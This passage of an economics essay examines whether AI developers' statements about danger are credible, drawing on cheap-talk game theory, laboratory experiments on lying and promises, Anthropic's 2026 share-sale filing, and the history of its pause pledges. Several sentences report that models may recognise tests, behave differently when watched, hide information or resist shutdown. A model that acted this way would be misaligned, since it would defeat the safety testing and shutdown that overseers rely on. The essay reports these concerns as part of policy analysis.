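| Investors | Buy, because danger implies capability, or sell, because it implies lawsuits and regulation | Mixed |
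| Regulators | Inspect more and restrict more, perhaps with rules that smaller rivals can't afford | Usually harmful |
| Staff | Join or stay if the company seems to act on the danger, leave if it doesn't | Mixed |
| Customers | Prefer a supplier that seems careful, but avoid a product that might misbehave | Mixed |
| The public | Demand restraint and oppose data centres | Harmful |

Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety (Associated Press, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Boston 25 News). It also lost a very large customer because it refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the two sides are still in court (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors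 include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

Some Anthropic employees know the facts and speak in public. In September 2026 one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right. He added, as The State of AI reported, that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A developer whose employees say such things publicly can't easily tell investors that the danger is minor.

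### Anthropic's prospectus and its essays

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which a company planning to sell shares in the United States must describe its business and its risks. On the cover, the company reminds investors of its duties as a public benefit corporation. Those duties could lead some investors to value the shares less, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI.

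Anthropic had already written a great deal for the public about the same dangers, so readers can compare what it told the two audiences.

The filing warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with great autonomy, and acknowledges that the concern exists within the company. The warning gives no probability, but Nolan reports that chief executive Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely for his newsletter, thezvi, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and downplays the danger.

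Anthropic was blunt with investors about narrower problems. In a draft filing that Reuters saw in September, it wrote that models' awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). In the published filing, it describes decisions to release a model as judgement calls. It also says it can't guarantee that it will recognise every capability it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

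The two audiences heard different things about pausing. In a June essay, Anthropic supported a pause in AI development, but only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). In a September essay, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The draft prospectus from the same month described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier", and Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay. Strictly speaking, these positions are compatible, because the essays are about what all developers should do together and the prospectus is about what one company will do in a competitive market. But someone who read only the essays would have expected more restraint than someone who read only the prospectus. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading,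 Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of a model without waiting for its rivals. Investors who had treated the draft prospectus as a complete guide would have underestimated Anthropic's willingness to slow down alone.

The widest difference concerns AI that builds better AI. In its June essay, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic told the public that this could bring enormous good but might also make humans more likely to lose control, and that the world should prepare for it. Investors learned that the company's models already write much of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research. Anthropic warns in the filing that misbehaving models could undermine that work and pass on flaws to their successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News reported. According to Mowshowitz, the company also told investors that its core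 plan is to "close the loop" of self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. So investors heard more than the public did about the danger and the company's determination to go ahead.

### Legal discipline or tailored messages?

The filing may be frank because the law punishes companies for misleading investors. Farrell and Gibbons give a similar example from accounting. During the inflation of the 1970s, firms could choose between accounting methods that made their profits look higher or lower. Higher reported profits impressed the stock market but also raised the firm's tax bill. They note that this was not cheap talk, because the tax depended on the reported figure itself and not on what the tax authority believed. Similarly, the wording of a prospectus can create a liability however investors interpret it.

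Companies can be sued for leaving out a real risk but are seldom sued for listing an unlikely one. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic's warning about humanity is therefore weaker evidence of what its leaders believe than it would be in a document where overstatement carried a penalty. However, Wang and Soni note that few companies, if any, have told investors that their technology could cause human extinction.

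Anthropic's earlier public statements probably made the warning unavoidable. If the company had told investors that the risk was negligible, any shareholder's lawyer could have quoted Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%. As Chakravorti notes, the company warns in the filing that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Farrell and Gibbons describe this kind of discipline, but here it works through courts as well as through the audiences' reactions, and it discourages the company from giving two audiences contradictory facts.

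On a less generous reading, Anthropic tells each audience what suits that audience. Citizens and legislators get essays about slowing down, while investors get a plan for staying ahead and an assurance that "the market will reward" safety. Both sets of documents are public, so in the model's terms the company is speaking to everyone. But few voters will read a 240,000-word filing, and public documents can work much like private conversations if one audience never looks at what another was told.

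The New Indian Express' *Anthropic warns investors AI could threaten humanity in its IPO prospectus*, by contrast, calls the warnings consistent with the company's earlier statements. That is largely true of the facts. The filing and the essays agree about what could go wrong because of liability, but they differ greatly in emphasis and in what they lead readers to expect from the company because each is tailored to its audience. An outsider should therefore give most weight to the filing's specific, unflattering statements of fact, such as the one about models that recognise tests, and much less to the general optimism about how the market will treat safety.

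### Senator Warren's questions

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei on 27 October. Her letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant*, set the filing's warning about humanity next to his own warning that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". She argued that the money from the share sale would speed up development of the technology he wanted to slow down.

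Warren asked ten questions and wanted answers by 3 November, according to Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026). The questions covered Anthropic's ties to partners such as Amazon and Broadcom and the grounds for a valuation near $2 trillion. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, adds that she asked whether the company's safety controls match its models' abilities, how a listing would affect the risks, and how much revenue growth comes from customers with no investment or financing ties to it. She also raised a problem the model leaves out, which is that index funds have to buy large companies' shares, so many people with retirement savings would become investors without having read any of the warnings.

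On the eve of the listing, Warren said that Anthropic "fails to answer for the potential threats to Americans' retirements", according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*. Outsiders can't infer much from a company's silence while it is selling shares, because US securities rules restrict what it can say publicly. But her question about safety controls is a good one, because any public answer would reach savers, regulators and the company's safety staff together, and the staff would know whether it was true.

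### What share prices reveal

Investors did not seem put off by the warning. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and that they closed at $97.17 on their first day, up 17%. Investors may still have believed the warning, because they mostly choose between one asset and another, and extinction would destroy them all. Suppose a share will be worth $150 in a year and a bond $110, with a 10% chance that everyone will be dead by then. The expected values fall to $135 and $99, but the share is still worth 36% more than the bond, so the investor's choice doesn't change. A 10% chance of an accident that halved the share's value and left the bond alone would matter more, because it would reduce the share's advantage to about 30%.

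Share prices are therefore a poor guide to the largest dangers, but they could still show whether investors punish a developer for being careful. The delay announced on 30 November looks like a test of that. Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 that day, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

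The rise doesn't show what caused it. Investors may have welcomed the delay as a sign of good management, or taken it as a hint that the next model was unusually powerful. They may have liked the new regulations that Amodei proposed in the same essay, or index funds may have been buying. The news may also have lowered the price a little while something else raised it a lot. To separate these explanations, a researcher would compare the price just before and just after the announcement, subtract the movement of similar companies' shares, and check whether the remainder was large compared with the share's usual movements. Anthropic's shares had been trading for only seven days and had risen by 17% on the first, so there was no usual range to compare with yet. At most, the figure shows that announcing a delay didn't cause a collapse.

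### Are danger claims marketing?

Critics have long suspected that Anthropic's warnings are advertisements. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the company called for a pause in June, days after confidentially filing to sell shares and two months after withholding a model called Mythos, which it said was too good at finding software flaws. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* describes the June essay as fascinating and potentially scary, and also as "great marketing".

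Amodei answered a similar charge in November 2025. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he said that people can verify some of Anthropic's claims now, and that others depend on the future, which the company won't always be right about. This is a fair reply for claims about what a model can already do, if outsiders are allowed to test it, but it doesn't help with forecasts.

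In the two-audience model, suppose that regulators still give the developer −2 when the danger is serious and +3 when it is minor, but that investors are so impressed by danger that they give it +5 and −5. The sums are then +3 and −2, so a developer with a fairly harmless model would also call it dangerous, and nobody should believe the claim. If investors instead gave +3 and −2, both sums would be +1 and the developer would tell the truth. To support their charge, critics therefore need to show that the appeal of danger claims to investors outweighs the restrictions and public hostility that such claims also bring. That hostility is not trivial. Gizmodo relayed a report that Anthropic would tell investors that the public's antipathy to AI and data centres is a key risk.

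Marketing explains some danger claims much better than others. Saying that a model is too good at hacking to release makes the product look powerful, but saying that models may resist shutdown, hide information, or behave differently when they notice a test makes it look unreliable, which few business customers want to hear. Anthropic has made both kinds of claim. Outsiders should discount the flattering kind more heavily, especially when a company is about to sell shares and gains most from seeming powerful.

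### Are they a bid for favourable rules?

Critics also accuse developers of describing dangers to get regulation that keeps competitors out. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that some in Silicon Valley regard Amodei as a "doomer" who wants to control AI's progress and shut out the competition. The charge makes economic sense for some rules. If compliance cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, but half the annual revenue of a start-up earning $100 million.

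The charge that developers seek regulation to hold back competitors is weaker when a rule applies only to the most capable models. In his November essay, Amodei called for government to block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety also improves. Such a rule would bind the leading developers first, including his own. It could still protect them later if followers found the same safeguards harder to afford. The useful evidence is therefore the details of what a developer asks for, and whether it still asks when a specific rule is close to becoming law.

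In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that government should license the most powerful AI models. The following month Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine (*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*) that in September 2022 the company had privately urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in the draft AI Act. OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and that it supported the act's aims.

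The two positions are compatible, because Altman wanted licences for future models more powerful than GPT-3. But the public proposal was for an American licence that might never exist, while the private argument was about a European rule that would soon have applied to products OpenAI was selling. An outsider who heard only the Senate testimony would have overestimated how much regulation the company was prepared to accept at the time.

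Time obtained the lobbying paper through freedom-of-information requests. If developers expected officials to publish every such paper, they would have to write for voters, staff and investors as well as officials, and this discipline would make some of their arguments more honest. Publication could also cause subversion, because a developer that would admit a weakness to a regulator in confidence might leave it out of a paper its investors could read. Regulators could publish what developers say about proposed rules, where the main temptation is to tell officials and voters different things, and keep confidential what developers disclose about faults in their own models.

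## What experiments show about unenforced words

The models so far assume that speakers don't mind lying and that listeners correct for every motive to lie. When researchers had students play similar games for real money, the students were more truthful and kept more promises than those assumptions predict. Listeners often misjudged how far to believe them.

### Speakers who reveal more than theory allows

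Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, turned the Crawford–Sobel model into a computer game. Their main sessions had 92 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round a speaker saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to a listener, who then chose an action from 1 to 9. The listener earned most by matching the secret number, while the speaker earned most if the action exceeded it by a fixed amount, called the bias. Everyone knew the bias, and no two people played each other twice.

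In the table, a correlation of 1 means one number follows the other exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The predictions are for the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias | Secret number and message: predicted, actual | Message and action: predicted, actual | Listener's average points: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 110.0, 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 95.4, 93.5 |
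| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 87.4, 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 71.6, 65.8 |

Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But at a bias of 4, where the only equilibrium is babbling, the messages still contained information. When a speaker said "5", the secret number was 1 in 44% of cases, because a speaker who saw 1 wanted the listener to choose 5, and it was 5 in another 29%. The secret number averaged 3.25 when the speaker said "5", so a listener who chose 3 would have earned about 80 points, compared with about 70 for taking the message literally.

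Listeners averaged 65.8 points, but they would have averaged 71.6 if they had ignored every message and always chosen 5. The messages were informative, but most listeners trusted them too much and lost money as a result. Listeners saw the secret number at the end of each round, yet Cai and Wang found no sign of learning over 31 rounds.

Lafky, Lai and Lim contrast two explanations for such excess honesty: people may dislike lying, or they may not think far enough ahead to lie well. Cai and Wang's data fit the second quite well. Cai and Wang could classify about three-quarters of participants by how many steps ahead they reasoned, starting with speakers who told the truth and listeners who believed it. At the next level, speakers named the action they wanted, and listeners subtracted the bias from what they heard.

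The difference matters for AI because a company can hire people to think several steps ahead more easily than it can acquire a conscience. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese participants, found the same excess honesty, but behaviour came closer to the theory when the game had three possible states instead of five, which suggests that some of the honesty came from confusion. The restricted messages don't seem to cause the excess honesty, since *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* found that people still revealed more than the theory predicts, and still exaggerated, when they could write freely.

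### Lies that cost someone else money

Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) used a simpler game that participants were less likely to misunderstand. They asked people to roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but honest reports from a large group would follow the known odds of a die. Fischbacher and Heusi estimated that 39% of first-time participants were fully honest and about 20% lied as much as they could. Many of the others lied but did not report the most profitable number.

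Uri Gneezy's *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005) studied lies that hurt another player, whereas lies in the die game cost only the experimenter money. The speaker knew how much each of two options would pay both players, and told the listener, truthfully or not, which option would earn the listener more. The listener, who knew none of the payoffs, then chose an option. Gneezy ran three versions with 75 pairs of students in each. He also had other participants choose between the same payoffs without sending a message.

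| Speaker's gain from a successful lie | Listener's loss | Speakers who lied | Participants who took the selfish option when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

In each version, many people who would have taken the money openly would not lie to get it, so generosity alone doesn't explain their reluctance. But the share of people who lied tripled when the gain rose from $1 to $10 and the harm stayed the same.

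These results give conflicting predictions about whether a developer tempted to understate a danger would do so. The possible harm is enormous, which should discourage lying, but the gain from lying is enormous too. The harm is also uncertain and falls on people the developer will never meet, while Gneezy's speakers knew that one particular person would lose $10.

### Promises between strangers

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested promises that a selfish person would always break. Their 460 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played a game once in anonymous pairs. The listener could take a safe payment, $5 for each player in one version and $7 in another, or trust the speaker. A trusted speaker could keep $14 and leave the listener nothing, or accept $10 and give the listener a five-in-six chance of $12. A listener who got nothing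 couldn't be sure that the speaker had cheated, because there was a one-in-six chance of getting nothing even if the speaker cooperated.

The share of speakers who cooperated rose from 34% when nobody could send messages to 57% when speakers could first write whatever they liked. Of the 48 who wrote a promise or statement of intent, 79% cooperated, compared with 33% of the 43 who didn't. Among cooperative speakers, 73% had promised, against 26% of selfish ones, so a promise multiplied the odds that a speaker was cooperative by about 2.9. That is strong evidence for an unenforced message to provide, and stronger than the hypothetical pledge that multiplied the odds that a developer was careful by 1.5.

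Charness and Dufwenberg attributed the result to guilt about disappointing others. Suppose a speaker minds each dollar of the listener's disappointment as much as losing 50 cents. If the listener thinks cooperation is 50% likely, they expect $5, and letting them down feels like losing $2.50. Cheating brings in an extra $4, so the speaker cheats. A promise that raised the listener's confidence above 80% would raise the guilt above $4, and the speaker would cooperate. In *Deception: The Role of Guilt* (2013), Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg argue that the same motive can account for Gneezy's results.

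Participants might instead have kept their promises to impress the researchers. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment in which the researchers couldn't link choices to people either, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) then separated guilt about disappointing someone from a wish to keep one's own word. In Jena, Germany, 192 students chatted in pairs before they knew which of them would decide how to split the money. Most promised to cooperate. The computer then gave half of the deciders a new partner, who had chatted with someone else. Deciders could read their new partner's earlier conversation, but the new partners didn't know about the switch, so they expected as much as before.

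| | Same partner | New partner, promised cooperation by someone else | New partner, promised nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider had made a promise | 73% cooperated | 54% | 52% |
| Decider had made no promise | 52% cooperated | 54% | 56% |

In Vanberg's experiment, another person's promise made no difference to what deciders did, although they knew it had raised their partner's hopes. If people kept promises mainly to avoid feeling guilty about disappointing others, deciders should have treated that promise like their own. Vanberg concluded that people keep promises because they gave their word, and his deciders felt bound only towards the person they had given it to.

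### How a dislike of lying changes the theory

In the Crawford–Sobel model, exact reports break down because a developer can always understate the danger a little more. If lying is unpleasant or otherwise harms the developer, the understatement stops growing at the point where a bigger lie would hurt the developer as much as it helped. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2009) analyses this case, and allows the harm from lying to be large enough to change what speakers say. Kartik's earlier paper considered harm so small that it only helped choose between equilibria.

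To adapt his model to the earlier example, let the developer report a number m for the danger t, and let k measure how much it dislikes lying:

developer's payoff = −(a − (t − b))² − k(m − t)²

Away from the ends of the scale, the developer understates the danger by about b/k, which is 0.20 when the bias b is 0.05 and k is 0.25. If the danger is 0.60, the developer reports 0.40. The regulator knows the size of the understatement, so it adds 0.20 and imposes a restriction of 0.60. Reporting 0.39 would bring the restriction 0.01 closer to what the developer wants and raise its payoff by about 0.001, but the bigger lie would lower its payoff by about the same amount.

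The developer badly understates the danger, but the regulator can still work it out, except at the mild end, where developers run out of lower numbers to report. Every developer whose danger is below about 0.20 reports 0, so the regulator can't tell them apart. Kartik finds that some speakers always make the same, most flattering claim, however much they dislike lying. Even so, the regulator learns far more than in the model where developers don't mind lying, in which the most reassuring message covered everything up to 0.53. The variance left in the regulator's estimate of the danger falls from 0.016 to less than 0.001.

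This requires the regulator to know k. A more scrupulous developer with a k of 1 would understate by only 0.05, so a report of 0.40 could mean 0.45 from one company and 0.60 from another. A member of the public who takes 0.40 literally is wrong in either case. *Preferences for Truthfulness* (Gibson, Tanner and Wagner, 2013) describes differences in truthfulness both between people and within the same person, so a regulator can't safely assume that one correction works for everybody.

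### Round prices in online bargaining

Free messages can also be informative when senders aren't motivated by conscience. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) studied millions of negotiations on an online marketplace. Sellers who listed an item at a multiple of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower than sellers who chose nearby, more precise prices. But their items were also 15% to 25% more likely to sell, so a seller in a hurry might reasonably choose a round price. Psychologists had treated round prices as a mistake and advised sellers to avoid them, according to NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* (2020).

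Suppose, with invented figures, that a precise price gives a seller a 50% chance of selling at $90, and a round price gives a 60% chance of selling at $81. For an impatient seller, who values the unsold item at $20, the precise price is worth $55 on average and the round price $56.60. For a patient seller, who values it at $60, they are worth $75 and $72.60. The impatient seller therefore prefers the round price and the patient seller the precise one, though either could type any number at no charge. As this explanation predicts, Backus and colleagues found that sellers who used round prices were also more willing to accept a similar offer.

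The sellers weren't randomly assigned to prices, so some of the difference may reflect what they were selling. An earlier version of the research, *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation* (2015), put the increase in the chance of a sale at only 3% to 5%. The direction was the same in both versions, and similar patterns appeared in house sales.

This result probably applies to companies better than the laboratory findings do, because it depends on what speakers want rather than on their reluctance to lie. For example, a developer might tell customers that it will delay releases whenever tests are unclear. Hospitals might welcome that, while start-ups that need the newest model would go elsewhere. A developer that planned to release quickly would therefore have a reason not to make the claim, since it would lose the customers it most wanted. It would have no such reason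 to withhold a reassurance that every audience rewards.

### From students to companies

The stakes are the most obvious difference. Breaking a promise in Santa Barbara brought in $4, while releasing a frontier model early could bring in billions. In the adapted model, if the money at stake grew fivefold and the dislike of lying stayed the same, k would in effect fall from 0.25 to 0.05. The formula would then give an understatement of 1, the full length of the scale, and most developers would make the mildest claim available. An executive receives only part of the company's gain, but that part can be far larger than anything an experimenter could offer.

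Companies also make decisions in groups, while the participants in these experiments decided alone. A developer's leaders might persuade one another that an embarrassing test result was inconclusive, though the company could guard against this by assigning someone to object.

Delegation may let people benefit from actions they wouldn't take themselves. For example, a chief executive could make a sincere safety promise and then reward managers only for meeting launch dates. The company could then break the promise without anyone in it feeling that they had broken their own word.

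Vanberg's results suggest that changes of leadership are an even bigger problem. His deciders ignored promises that other people had made, and a new chief executive is in a similar position with a predecessor's pledge. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because a successor speaks for the same company and may feel bound by its promises, whereas Vanberg's deciders had no connection with the person who had made the promise. Still, outsiders should rely less on conscience to keep a pledge once the leader who made it has left. A public pledge may also bind its author less than one made to a particular person, such as the head of a safety team or a government agency.

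Lawyers can reduce the discomfort of lying by changing the words. Lundquist et al. (2009), in *The Aversion to Lying*, found that people disliked lying more when the lie was bigger or the promise stronger, and that freely worded messages produced the fewest lies. A lawyer who changes "we will stop" to "we may consider stopping" weakens the promise, which makes it easier for the company to continue. Deception also doesn't require lying, as Sobel (2019) notes in *Lying and Deception in Games*. A developer could truthfully say that a model passed every test it ran, without mentioning the test it cancelled. Legal review probably removes some false statements, especially now that California can fine developers for them, but the true statements that remain may be less informative than an engineer's own words.

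Companies have some reasons to be honest that the students in these experiments lacked. The students were anonymous and usually met only once, while developers make statements for years to journalists, employees and rivals who remember them. A company's lie also usually requires several people to stay silent, and any of them might object or leave. These pressures could make a company more honest than its leaders would be in private, but they depend on someone discovering the lie.

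The laboratory results therefore justify only a little extra trust in a large developer's official pledges. They justify more trust in a specific statement by a named person who knows the facts, chose the words and will make the decision. Even then, it would be a mistake to expect a company with billions at stake to keep its promises at the 79% rate found among strangers in Santa Barbara.

### What listeners get wrong

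Cai and Wang's listeners believed too much, but Charness and Dufwenberg's listeners gave too little weight to whether the speaker had promised. In the version where listeners could take a safe $7 instead of trusting the speaker, trusting one who had promised would have earned $8.33 on average, but a third of listeners refused. Some may have disliked the risk. Trusting a speaker who had made no promise would have earned only $1.60 on average, yet 28% of listeners did so. This second mistake cost more, because speakers who could have promised for free and didn't were usually planning to keep the money.

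The public is more likely to make the mistake Cai and Wang's listeners made when it hears a developer's reassurances, because these are factual claims that the developer has an obvious motive to slant. Experience may not correct the mistake. Cai and Wang's listeners failed to improve even though they learned the truth within minutes, and people who hear that a model is safe may wait years to learn whether it is, or never learn.

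In 2016 eBay's German site began letting desktop users attach a written message to an offer. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) found in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* that the feature cut failed negotiations by 14% among the people who used it. Users took it up at once, but the benefit came later, which is consistent with regular traders learning how to use it.

Regulators could learn in a similar way by recording each developer's claims about its models and comparing them with what outside testers later found. If a developer had repeatedly understated its models' hacking ability by about the same amount, the regulator could add that amount to the next claim. The regulator would have to estimate the amount again after a change of leadership or a large rise in the stakes, because either could change how much the developer was willing to distort its claims.

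## Pledges to pause or slow development

A developer has the most at stake when it promises to stop work on its most valuable product, because pausing costs revenue and gives rivals time to catch up. Outsiders would therefore learn a great deal from a pledge to pause if careless developers refused to make it. Whether they would refuse depends heavily on the pledge's wording.

### Four ways to promise a pause

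| Wording | Developer that would decline to say it | Why an insincere developer might say it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| "We will pause if safeguards are missing" | One that plans to carry on regardless and expects to pay heavily for backing out | Backing out may be cheap |
| "We will pause if rivals do" | One that expects to win the race or thinks the danger is slight | Rivals may never agree to pause |
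| "We will pause if we are well ahead" | One that wants a lead in order to use it | It may never be well ahead, and it judges its own lead |
| "If we came to believe it unsafe, we would stop" | Only one willing to say that it would knowingly build unsafe AI | Nobody else can observe what it believes |

A promise to pause whenever safeguards are missing is the most demanding of these pledges, because it applies whatever rivals do. Suppose, with invented figures, that any developer gains 7 from being believed, and that there is an even chance its models will one day become too capable for its safeguards. If that happened, a careful developer would lose 12 by pausing and a careless one would lose 20, while either would lose 15 through lost trust if it broke the promise. The careful developer would pause, for an average loss of 6, and come out 1 ahead by making the promise. The careless one would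 break it, for an average loss of 7.5, and end up 0.5 behind, so it would do better not to promise. The promise is then self-committing, because the careful developer would keep it, and self-signalling, because only the careful developer gains by making it.

But a developer can also withdraw a pledge instead of breaking it. If each developer loses only 5 by withdrawing, both will make the pledge and withdraw it when the time comes, so outsiders learn nothing from hearing it. In this example, the careless developer will make the pledge unless it would lose more than 14 by withdrawing.

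Promising to pause if rivals do is much easier than promising to pause alone. In the earlier example, where two developers each earn 5 a year by racing and 9 by going slowly together, even a purely selfish developer could want to make and keep a joint promise. A front-runner that expected to earn 10 a year from the race would decline. The promise therefore shows that a developer prefers a joint pause to a race, but not that it would give up anything alone. If every developer makes this promise, they can all continue racing without breaking it, because none has promised to pause first.

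The value of a promise to pause when well ahead depends on the size of the lead. If safeguards take five months to build, a developer with a twelve-month lead can pause and still be seven months ahead, but one with a three-month lead would end up two months behind. A developer that sought a lead to dominate the market would not want to make this promise, because outsiders would expect it to stop when it was winning, but a developer that never expects to be far ahead gives up nothing by making it.

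Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, made a promise of the last kind. He called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, said he believed building AI safely was possible, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Read closely, this promise applies only if Anthropic concludes that nobody there knows how AI could ever be built safely, not if a particular model seems unsafe. A company has a strong incentive to put off a conclusion that would close its business. Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice if safe development became impossible, or why he would then stop.

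Even a sincere developer might not stop when outsiders expect it to. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley imagines a developer that gives itself an 80% chance of building advanced AI without disaster and its rivals a 60% chance. Stopping alone would then make disaster more likely, even though continuing carries a one-in-five chance of it. By this reasoning, a developer would continue even at 59% if it gave its rivals only 58%. Outsiders therefore need to know whether a developer that pledges to stop would do so when its work is unsafe in itself or only when it is less safe than its rivals' work.

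### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safeguards its models required. It would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months, and would pause training if a test gave a warning before the next level's security measures were ready. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which would have made the promise to pause easier to keep.

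The policy allowed one large exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state whose reckless development was about to cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary competition did not qualify as an emergency. In a footnote about avoiding a "race to the bottom", Anthropic said that another company's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own models to be dangerous.

People later disagreed about how firm this promise had been. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if safeguards fall behind. But *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement supporting the British government's policy on the subject, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of a policy Anthropic was adopting unilaterally. A reader of that statement could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would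 pause even if nobody else did.

Anthropic weakened the promise in stages. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the second version of the policy, from October 2024, widened the emergency exception. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still promised to pause training if its security fell short, but said in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then admit how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

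Anthropic had already removed another condition for pausing by then. In 2023 it had promised to define the fourth safety level, and the warning tests for it, before training any model that needed the third. It dropped this requirement in March 2025, saying that it added unnecessary complexity. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model to reach the third level, with safeguards for that level. The dropped requirement might have delayed the model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's web page of past policy versions did not highlight the change, which appeared only in a marked-up copy linked from the page. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated".

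The pledge had some effect while it stood. In February 2025, safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that he delayed the release for nearly a week of tests, which found the model less capable than staff had feared. Anthropic also says the policy led it to build filters against weapons requests, which were ready when Claude Opus 4 needed them. The pledge may therefore have led the company to finish its safeguards in time to avoid a long pause.

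### Version 3.0

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the promise to pause. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its firm commitments are more modest, such as keeping the third-level protections it already had. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

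The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy still had an appendix with two narrower promises to delay. Both concern models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
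| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |

These promises are versions of "if we are well ahead" and "if rivals do". Amodei wrote in November that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which implies that Anthropic will rarely be well ahead. Developers also keep their unreleased models secret, so clear evidence that nobody else is close would be hard to get. The other promise lapses if any competitor with such a model lacks good safeguards, so it depends on the least careful of them.

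Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others pressed on, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In the accompanying announcement, it gave three more reasons: its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to support a strong public case that the danger called for joint action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards it would eventually need. On the last point, it cited research by RAND, a US policy institute, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that the company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective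 regulation.

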